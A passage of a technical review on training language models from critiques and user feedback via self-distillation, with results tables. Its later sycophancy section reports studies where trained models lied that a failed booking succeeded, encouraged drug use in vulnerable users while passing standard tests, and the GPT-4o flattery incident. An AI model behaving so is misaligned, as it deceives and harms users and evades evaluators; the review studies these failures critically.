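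Other remedies weaken the teacher's influence. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) gradually reduces the weight of distillation during training, and outperforms GRPO on all the benchmarks in the paper. In *DemoPSD* (2026), the student follows the self-teacher less where their probabilities differ sharply, on the assumption that such differences reflect information the student can't have. That assumption seems risky for critiques, because the sharpest difference in the Python example is at the mistake.

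Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the wider literature on self-distillation in mathematics and find that the dominant failure is collapse, a progressive narrowing of the reasoning a model can produce. They also warn that a single AIME question is worth more than three points and that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15. A 40% drop averaged over many samples is hard to attribute to chance, but many of the gains claimed for remedies are only a few points and could be due to chance.

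### Training the teacher to use feedback

All these methods rely on the self-teacher to locate mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether it can, using three Qwen3 models at Meta that had a worked solution in view. After a flawed start, the 8B model reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time with the worked solution and 63.0% without it. But when asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, the three models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed ones. The models may have recovered by following the worked solution without noticing the mistake.

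Showing the teacher the solution also helped training less than one might expect. The largest gains came when the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not, and in that setup the 4B and 8B students learned more from a teacher that saw only the problem. A critique might help more than a solution because it identifies the mistake, but Qiu and Agarwal did not test critiques either. They also asked the model for a verdict in words, and a model's token probabilities may reflect an error that it fails to report.

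Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, train the self-teacher as well as the student. Their method, variational policy distillation (VPD), alternates between two steps. In the first, the self-teacher learns from the student's successes and failures, each with its own feedback c. The method gives every answer a score:

```
s = β · log( π_T(y | x, c) / π(y | x) )
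```

For the answer the student wrote, this is β times the sum of SDPO's token advantages. Training raises s for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones. VPD uses a loss related to DPO that treats each answer separately. Ordinary DPO doesn't fit because the two answers in a pair would have different feedback in their prompts. In the second step, the student learns from the improved self-teacher as in SDPO. The student and self-teacher share one set of weights.

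The feedback came from programs that check answers, other attempts at the same problem, or the model's own critiques. VPD outperformed SDPO and standard reinforcement learning on scientific reasoning and programming. On difficult mathematics, and when training started from a base model, it delayed the collapse seen with other self-distillation methods, but reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards still gave the best results.

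## Does the content of the critique matter?

A critique may only make a model try again, or it may also tell the model that its answer is wrong, point to the faulty step or give away the solution. In 2026, several researchers separated these effects by changing the text of the critique and keeping the rest of the training the same. They mostly used mathematics problems and logic puzzles.

### Training the first attempt towards the second

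In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (February 2026), Song, Chen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), their term for training in which a model receives critiques that it won't have in later use. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques written by a judge, a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

In one example, the learner has to find the shortest path through a small grid. It answers "infeasible", reasoning that the way is blocked. The judge replies that the learner could have moved down from the second cell, and lists the remaining cells to the destination. The learner's second attempt has the right moves.

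The self-distillation variant, RLTF-SD, trains the model to write this second attempt y₁ when it sees only the original prompt x. The gradient is

```
A · ∇ log π( y₁ | x ),   where A = r(y₁) − b
```

Here r(y₁) is the reward of the second attempt and b is the baseline, or expected reward. Training also includes ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. ILF also trains on revisions, but it imitates only successful ones, whereas here a failed revision can have a negative A, in which case training makes it less likely. SDPO needs no revision because it re-scores the first attempt.

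### The right baseline

GRPO would set b to the average reward of a group of second attempts. If each of N attempts is correct with probability p, they all get the same reward with probability

```
p^N + (1 − p)^N
```

When all eight attempts in a group succeed, every advantage A is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. This happens in about two thirds of groups if the success rate is 95%, and in 92% of groups if it is 99%. Better critiques would raise the success rate, so the model would learn less from them, even if most of its first attempts still failed.

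Song and colleagues instead set the baseline b to the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, and so are all eight revisions. Then b is 0.25 and each revision gets an A of 0.75, where the usual average would give zero. As the first attempts improve, b approaches 1 and the updates shrink toward zero. The updates are also zero if every first attempt and every revision fails, so when no first attempt is correct, the critiques have to lead to at least some correct revisions.

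Strictly, each revision should also have an importance-sampling weight, as in the analysis of ILF. Here the weight is the revision's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. On AIME24 problems, the two log-probabilities differed by 142 on average, a factor of more than 10^61. Song and colleagues dropped the weights and accepted some bias. In their comparisons, keeping the weights within fixed limits made training unstable. The usual group average and copying only the correct revisions both did worse than the first-attempt baseline.

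### Predicting the critique

The feedback-modelling variant, RLTF-FM, trains the model to write the judge's critique c of its first attempt y₀. It adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts:

```
0.2 · average of −log π( c | x, y₀ )
```

A failed attempt earns no reward, but its critique still gives the model up to 200 words to learn from. In a simplified model of training, Song and colleagues show that estimating even one component of the gradient from rewards takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, where ε is the success rate. The untrained learner solved 3.4% of the path puzzles, so it would need roughly 30 attempts.

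Critique fine-tuning, which like RLTF-FM trains a model to write critiques, badly damaged instruction following in an earlier experiment. RLTF-FM may avoid this because it also keeps training the model to answer, but its paper doesn't test instruction following.

A model trained this way can criticise and revise its own answers without the judge. Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first few. They also tried rewarding self-critiques that led to correct revisions. In mathematics, this helped little unless the model was also learning to predict the judge's critiques.

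### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

The table gives scores for first attempts, made without any critique. The top five rows show percentages of correct answers, and the writing scores run from 1 to 10. In Knights and Knaves, some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the model must work out which are which. "GRPO, two attempts" means that the model saw critiques and revised its answers during training, but without either of the new losses.

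| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Feedback Descent | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 5.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Distances in a matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
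| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The puzzle gains are very large, but a single program generated both the training and the test puzzles. Some of the gap also arose because GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" on the path puzzles, whatever the grid looked like. In mathematics, the new methods beat GRPO by four and eight points on MATH500, and by about half a question out of 30 on AIME24.

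GRPO also had no access to the judge, a model about 30 times the size of the learner. None of the baselines learned from solutions written by the judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the critiques themselves and how much from access to a stronger model.

Feedback Descent improves a piece of text, here the learner's prompt, without changing the model's weights. An evaluator compares each new version with the best one so far and explains its choice, and the accumulated explanations guide the next edit (*Feedback Descent*, 2025). The method achieved nothing on the puzzles, probably because no prompt can supply a skill that the 8B model lacks. It did much better than GRPO on stories but worse than the untrained model on varied writing. A prompt tuned for stories may be wrong for a business report, so optimising text can overgeneralise too.

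This was a small test of Feedback Descent. Song and colleagues rebuilt the method because no public code existed. They ran five rounds with at most 200 training examples per task, compared with 19,800 puzzles for the methods that change the weights. They report that more examples did not help much.

### A verdict or a generic remark

Song and colleagues tested whether the content of a critique matters by replacing each critique with one sentence stating that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. RLTF-SD then did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. For GRPO with two attempts, the change made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, because that method doesn't train the first attempt on the revision.

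So a critique contributes more than a verdict, but the extra information may simply be the answer, as in the grid example. In another example, the learner had to maximise a sum of cubes and made a mistake in the last addition. The critique gave the correct total, 56,841, which was the answer to the problem.

A Knights and Knaves critique revealed less of the solution. It criticized the learner for believing a character without proof and suggested testing assumptions. The revision identified all five characters correctly, but its fourteen steps don't derive the result. RLTF-SD would still reinforce those steps, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

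*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests critiques and answers separately. The student is Qwen3-1.7B, and a larger Qwen3 model is both teacher and critic. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher lists the errors with a short fix for each. The student keeps its text up to the last error and writes a new ending with the list and the reference answer in its prompt. The teacher scores this ending with the same information in its own prompt, and the student then learns from the scores without the list or the answer in its prompt. The student averaged 54.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% after ordinary distillation from the teacher.

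| Text shown during the rewrite | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Critique and reference answer | – |
| Critique only | −0.85 |
| Generic feedback | −1.46 |
| Reference answer only | −5.90 |

Differences below about 0.5 points could be chance. The reference answer on its own was worse than no rewriting, probably because the student learned to state an answer without reasoning towards it. More surprisingly, generic feedback kept about two thirds of the gain. But the critique apparently still determined where the student restarted, so the generic version may have benefited from the critique even though the student didn't see it.

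The paper also explains why a teacher needs a critique in its prompt. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it reached the right answer 82% of the time from scratch, but only 29% of the time when continuing from near the end of a wrong student answer. In those cases it often ended with the student's own wrong answer. Yet when the teacher was asked to list errors, about three quarters of those it flagged were real, no matter how far the answer had gone wrong.

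Other experiments also suggest that part of the benefit does not depend on the specific content. *OPSRD* (2026) gave the teacher a role instruction instead of a critique. A neutral instruction improved the model by 2.5 points. An expert role added another 1.85 points, with an interval from −0.28 to 3.98, so the extra gain could be zero. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) gave the teacher a full solution, only the answer, or the answer with unreliable reasoning. Scores on AIME24 were 77.3%, 76.8% and 76.9%, respectively. But the teacher knew the right answer in all three cases, so this comparison can't show what happens when the added text is wrong.

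Robert and Qader ask researchers to include a run with empty or random added text, because without one, a gain from critiques could be due to the longer prompt rather than to what the critiques say.

### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

Kara and Ersoy compared critiques with reference solutions in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (June 2026). The solver was Qwen3-1.7B, and a frozen QwQ-32B wrote the critiques. As in SDPO, a self-teacher re-scored each answer with either the critique or the reference solution in its prompt. Both self-distillation runs used the same loss and settings.

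The critic reads the solver's attempt and the reference solution. It marks each step as correct or incorrect and copies the correct steps up to the first mistake. It then replaces the faulty step and continues to the final answer in the solver's notation. This step-aligned critique therefore includes a complete solution, as the reference condition does. It differs mainly in staying close to the solver's own words.

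The models answered each of 30 test problems twelve times.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Step-aligned critiques beat GRPO by 16.11 points in average accuracy and reference solutions by 5.27. On the 30 test problems, their lead over reference solutions is one problem in the last column and four problems in majority answers. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint for each method and each measure, which makes the scores too high. By the end of training, the lead over GRPO in average accuracy had shrunk to about eight points. These results all come from one dataset, with 282 training problems.

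### Which tokens change

The token advantages suggest why the wording matters. Suppose a correct step begins with "Let", and the solver gave that word a probability of 0.5. If the self-teacher's prompt contains a copy of the step, it might give "Let" a probability of 0.9, for an advantage of +0.59. If the prompt instead contains a reference solution that starts the same step with "Set", the probability might drop to 0.2 and the advantage to −0.92, and training would push the model away from "Let" even though the step is correct.

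In the examples Kara and Ersoy plotted, reference solutions produced negative advantages across almost the whole answer, even when the answer was correct. Step-aligned critiques produced positive advantages on correct steps and a sharp drop around the mistake. When the solver's approach had failed from the start, the critic had little to copy, so it wrote its own solution, and the advantages looked similar to those from a reference solution.

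Small changes to the critique could undo this effect. If the critic copied the faulty step before correcting it, the self-teacher tended to repeat the mistake, and advantages were positive almost everywhere. If the critic wrote only "This step is correct" instead of copying the step, advantages on the correct text turned negative. Kara and Ersoy suggest that this happens because language models tend to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in the prompt. This tendency could also explain why SDPO did worse when the self-teacher's prompt included the failed attempt.

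*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a blog post from Gensyn, where Kara and Ersoy work, gives a simpler case. A Python program contains `i % 3 = 0`, and the feedback is that line 4 has a syntax error and may need `==`. The largest changes in probability are at the bug. In a second case, the feedback is to put tags around the final answer, and the changes again concentrate there. But this feedback also lists what the model should keep, including the equation and the sentence before the answer. A user who only asks for tags might get a less focused change.

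One of the paper's examples shows that a precise signal can still be wrong. The problem is to count the solutions of 2x + 3y = 763. The solver considers all integers and answers that there are infinitely many, which is right for the question as written. The reference solution counts only non-negative integers and gives 127. The critic follows the reference and marks the solver's step as an error, so training teaches the model to assume an unstated condition.

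### Would this limit side effects?

A signal that leaves correct steps alone should cause fewer accidental changes in style. It might also preserve useful words such as "wait", which self-distillation from full solutions tends to remove. A critic that copies a correct step would also copy any hesitation in it, so nothing in the critique would lead the self-teacher to lower the probability of those words.

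But Kara and Ersoy did not test for side effects. They measured accuracy on problems like those in training, and the advantages describe only how training pushes the tokens of one answer. As with SDPO, we would need to test the model on other prompts to learn whether a change spreads, for example whether the model starts putting tags around its answers to history questions.

The divergence between teacher and student doesn't reliably predict how useful the training will be either. Qiu and Agarwal found that adding a solution to the teacher's prompt increased this divergence in all 12 settings they measured. The increase was nearly twice as large for answers written in thinking mode, but training on answers written without it gave the largest lasting gains. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that added text can increase the divergence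 without making the training more useful.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* includes tests outside mathematics, where critiques made little overall difference. The model trained with critiques averaged 70.7% on these tests, compared with 70.5% after ordinary distillation, with modest declines on programming tests.

### Weak critics for stronger models

The critics in these experiments were larger than the models they criticised. This isn't possible for the strongest model, which has no stronger model to criticise it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (May 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues tested critics weaker than the models they criticised, reasoning that a critic may be able to spot a missing condition in an answer without being able to solve the problem.

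The first experiment involved no training. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, answered a prompt, a 3.8-billion-weight version criticised the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The experiment didn't test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from revising at all.

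For training, Phi-4 wrote eight answers to each prompt, the weak model criticised each one, and Phi-4 revised them. A critique had to pass two checks:

- The revised answer had to be correct.
- The critique had to be relevant to the original answer and useful for revising it.

The second check guarded against vague critiques that happened to precede a good revision. The student then learned from a self-teacher that had a critique that passed the checks in its prompt, much as in SDPO. Each round repeated this process with new answers.

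Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, still below the 72.1% that the untrained model reached when it could read a critique and revise. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base learned from critiques by Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 129 science questions. Accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The training loss rose throughout. The evidence on science questions is weak, since the largest gain was only about five questions.

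The supervision is also stronger than it sounds, because the first check requires someone to know whether an answer is correct. Supervisors may lack that knowledge once a model becomes more capable than they are.

### When the critique is wrong

Jin and colleagues tested misleading critiques only on the untrained Phi-4. For each question, they searched up to 16 runs for a critique that had turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. If they found one, they used it for all the answers to that question. They did the same with a critique that had turned an incorrect answer into a correct one. The table gives the share of GPQA Diamond questions with at least one correct final answer.

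| Critique | Four attempts | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 83.8% |
| Written for each answer | 77.3% | 90.4% |
| Helpful one, reused | 80.3% | 92.4% |
| Random one, reused | 72.2% | 87.4% |
| Misleading one, reused | 68.2% | 83.3% |

With four attempts, misleading critiques lowered scores by more than six points compared with no critique. The researchers chose the helpful and misleading critiques by the results those critiques had already produced on the same questions, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds.

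With sixteen attempts on IFEval, the model scored 88.0% even with misleading critiques, compared with 77.8% with no critique. Rereading an answer is apparently enough for the model to notice an instruction it missed, whatever the critique contains. On science questions, the model has less to check its answer against, so a wrong critique can do more damage.

Jin and colleagues report no training run with unfiltered critiques, so the benefit of the two checks is unknown. The checks can't catch a critique that agrees with a faulty answer key. For the equation 2x + 3y = 763, if the solver had changed its answer from "infinitely many" to 127, the revision would have counted as correct, and the critique would probably have passed.

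## Learning from what users say next

The critiques discussed so far came from annotators, programs or other models. Chat services collect similar feedback for free, because users often react to an answer in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains models on these messages with SDPO, the self-distillation method that re-scores an old answer with feedback in the prompt.

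### The hindsight policy

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet, with the instruction to answer only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

The training program adds this reply to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and the model recalculates how likely each word of its original answer is. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model with this longer prompt the hindsight policy. It is SDPO's self-teacher with the user's message as the feedback. The words after "YES" are less likely under the longer prompt, so training makes them less likely when the prompt contains only the question.

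Many user messages don't comment on the last answer. The researchers plotted the advantages for 24 example conversations. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had large negative advantages. When a user who had asked for an email next asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout. Some unrelated messages produced slightly positive advantages, so a change of topic can count as mild approval even if the user overlooked a mistake. If a user gives up and leaves, training gets nothing from the last answer because no message follows it. The plots are illustrations and don't show how often unrelated messages do harm in a large dataset.

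A follow-up message can be relevant without being a correction. In the email example, the user may have liked the first draft and wanted a second one for a different reader. Training still makes informal words less likely in response to the original request.

### Chats with a different model

Ideally, the model would train on reactions to answers it has just written. The main experiments instead used logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the users were reacting to other models. Correcting for this would require the probabilities those models gave to their tokens, which the logs don't contain. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore skipped the correction and minimised the usual SDPO loss on the logged answers.

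This approximation brings back a weakness of fine-tuning on someone else's text, since the model practises on partial answers that GPT-3.5 began. It also wastes some complaints, because a newer model may never have made the mistake. But the model doesn't just copy the logged answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judges answers to general requests, from 37.9% to 18.9%. SDPO on the same conversations raised it to 46.1%.

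### Does training maximise a hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical reading in which SDPO implicitly maximises a reward that only the user knows. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that, after a conversation x and an answer y, users choose their next message o with probability

```
p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · exp( r(x, y, o) ) / Z(x, y)
```

where p(o | x) is how common the message is after this prompt in general, and r is the user's reward for sending it after the answer y. The second is that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule:

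```
π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)
```

Together they give the advantage of a whole answer:

```
log( π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ) = log( p(o | x, y) / p(o | x) ) = r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y)
```

The average of the right-hand side over the messages the user might send is r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), which is the hidden reward minus a correction.

The correction is a problem because Z here depends on the answer as well as the prompt, so the answer with the highest average advantage need not have the highest reward. In the derivation of DPO, the matching term Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels. The average advantage is the KL divergence between the distribution of messages that follow this answer and the distribution of messages that follow the prompt in general. It is large whenever an answer makes the user's reaction predictable, whatever that reaction is. Suppose a model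 is equally likely to give answer A, which users thank it for 90% of the time, and answer B, which they complain about 90% of the time. Both answers have an average advantage of 0.37.

The second assumption doesn't fit the YES-or-NO example either. By Bayes' rule, the complaint is evidence that the model wrote too much, so conditioning on it should make the long answer more likely. The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues has the same formula and, as Bayes' rule predicts, writes worse answers when its prompt contains criticism. The hindsight policy instead makes the long answer less likely, presumably because its prompt presents the message as guidance. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their assumptions as idealised, and their experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proposition.

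### Results on real conversations

The training data came from WildFeedback, a subset of about 3% of WildChat weighted towards conversations with complaints, corrections or requests for revision. About 14,000 of its conversations contain a follow-up message, and these provided roughly 50,000 interactions. The table shows scores before and after training. The last row gives scores after training on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead.

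| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
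| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most scores rose, but many of the changes are a few tenths of a point, and the researchers give no margins of error for these tests. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but its score on the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and programming, dropped from 9.0 to 7.8. It may have learned more about how users like answers to look than about how to get them right. The researchers chose the learning rate using this model, which may help explain why its AlpacaEval gain is so much larger than the others.

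Qwen3-8B's creative writing score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. Its score on the same test had fallen to 11.1 after SDPO on programming problems, so the narrow data probably caused that drop, rather than self-distillation itself.

No training run paired each answer with a reply from a different conversation, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on what users wrote.

### Adapting to one user

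Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on one simulated user at a time. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. Qwen3-8B simulated the user and judged the summaries. After 50 interactions, the trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original, and after 200 it won more than 95%. It did as well as, and sometimes better than, the original model with a description of the user in its prompt. When the user's preference changed to detailed and professional text after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

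A second experiment trained Qwen3-8B on three user preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The user profiles included dislikes of emojis, filler praise such as "Good question", and heavy formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users and acted as the judge. Qwen3-8B continued to follow the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones.

These results concern style only. The researchers told the judge to ignore factual correctness, so a summary that became casual and wrong could still win. They also did not test whether the model applied a preference only where it was relevant, which Stephan and colleagues tested with near-scope prompts.

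### Preference pairs from complaints

User complaints can also identify the rejected response in a preference pair. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same collection of conversations, in which GPT-4 had labelled users as satisfied or dissatisfied using criteria it derived from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. About 12% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, so there are more complaints to train on.

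Training begins with a warm start on 491 pairs in which a revised answer had satisfied a previously dissatisfied user. In the main stage, the answer that drew a complaint becomes the rejected answer. The model in training writes the chosen answer after reading the conversation, the complaint and an instruction to improve. Nobody checks that the new answer is better. After a round of ordinary DPO, the updated model writes new chosen answers for the same complaints, and the process repeats.

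Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other methods. SPIN treats answers that satisfied users as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers but uses the user's complaint only for the chosen one. The table shows results after two rounds for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights. WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users. The adjusted AlpacaEval figure corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

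| | WildBench, 7B / 14B | AlpacaEval, 7B / 14B | AlpacaEval adjusted, 7B / 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 / 55.1 | 37.7 / 36.7 | 39.7 / 43.6 |
| Warm start only | 49.1 / 54.9 | 42.7 / 40.3 | 42.1 / 45.8 |
| SPIN (less data) | 37.9 / 44.0 | 20.6 / 18.6 | 29.0 / 30.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 46.2 / 51.4 | 35.8 / 32.9 | 37.1 / 37.9 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 / 58.3 | 46.6 / 45.3 | 42.7 / 44.9 |

DRIFT clearly beat the other two methods, both of which made the models worse. Its AlpacaEval win rates rose by about nine points over the starting point, but by only 3.0 and 1.4 points after adjusting for length. The larger model's WildBench answers became 22% longer, and its length-adjusted win rate ended slightly below the warm start's.

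In DRIFT, complaints seem to have served mainly to mark answers as bad, and their content mattered little. When the 7B model wrote its chosen answers without seeing the complaints, it still scored 51.0 on WildBench and 45.5% on AlpacaEval. DRIFT also produced similar WildBench gains on a dataset where GPT-4's scores, not users, determined the rejected answers. Much of the benefit may come from contrasting the current model's own answers with weak answers by other models.

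### When users reward flattery

Users are biased critics. Some will thank a model for agreeing with them and complain when it corrects them. Sycophancy is a model's excessive tendency to agree with or please the user.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users. They trained the model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a method related to DPO that doesn't require paired responses. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who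 wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting vulnerable, with background notes that suggested they were gullible. The model learned to recognize and encourage these users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the behavior but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

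A real case followed on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

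OpenAI's tests before release missed the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. However, a trial that measures whether users like a model can't easily show that it has learned to please them too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead.

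### The conditions for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a learned reward makes this worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with probability p. Under the best policy for the penalised reward objective behind DPO, that probability changes by

```
p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z
```

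where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose the original model agrees with the user 20% of the time (p = 20%), and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.3 higher than every correcting one. At β = 1, agreement rises to 25%. At β = 0.1, where the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker, it rises to 83%. With the same β of 0.1, a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach 17%. A small bias in the reward can therefore have a large effect, though a smaller one if the model starts out sure of the facts.

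To see how common such biases are, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers (0.3 in the example), but they did not train a model this way, and the method requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

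They traced the bias to the people who compare answers. They conjectured, but did not test, that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share any misconception in the prompt. If this is true, it matters a great deal here, since a user reacting to a chatbot has always written the prompt.

Sycophancy may also have causes other than biased raters. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed several open models, including OLMo 3, through training and found that supervised fine-tuning usually increased sycophancy the most. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) instead links the problem to the choice of model that generates the preference data. In OLMo 3, sycophancy rose markedly during DPO, but *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026)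 found almost no sycophantic signal in the data, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behavior only slightly. Deleting conversations in which users reward flattery may therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

### Words instead of thumbs

All the evidence of harm above comes from scores or labels. GPT-4o's update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, Williams and colleagues simulated such ratings, and the 2026 analysis concerns rewards learned from comparisons. DRIFT starts from users' words but reduces them to little more than a label. It showed no increase in toxic answers or successful jailbreaks in safety tests, but those tests didn't cover sycophancy.

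SDPO from user messages uses the words themselves and has no score to maximise, which might limit the problem, but it could still arise in two ways. First, positive reactions were among the messages that produced strong advantages, so a flattering answer that draws warm thanks could become more likely. Second, some user corrections are false. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user insists that it is Sydney. If the probability of "Canberra" drops from 0.95 to 0.60 when this message is added to the context, its advantage is −0.46, and training pushes the model away from the right answer. This would affect the model's first answer, before anyone objects, so a test that checks only whether a model gives in when challenged might miss it.

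Current models defer to users in this way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added users' suggestions to factual questions, half of them wrong and half right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the suggestions that contradicted its own answer, and Claude Opus 5 adopted 21%. When the source was described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% and Opus 5 adopted 27%. Opus 5 resisted users better, but it was also much less likely to accept good corrections. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened useful updating.

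The hindsight policy depends on this tendency to update. The more readily a model revises its answers in response to users, the more it would learn from them, including some of their mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish benign messages from adversarial ones. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the hindsight prompt, but did not test this.

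Nobody appears to have published a test of whether self-distillation from user messages increases sycophancy. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) warn that personalisation could create a feedback loop that reinforces a user's false beliefs, but they measured only how well the models matched preferences. On writing style, plain self-distillation won 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons with the original models. They also tested versions that give the model a list of guesses about the user's preferences, each with a confidence score, and the best of these won 88.9% to 92.1%. The experiment with the user who disliked "Good question" suggests that learning from user messages can also reduce flattery, at least for users who complain about it.

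## Teaching a grader from expert comments

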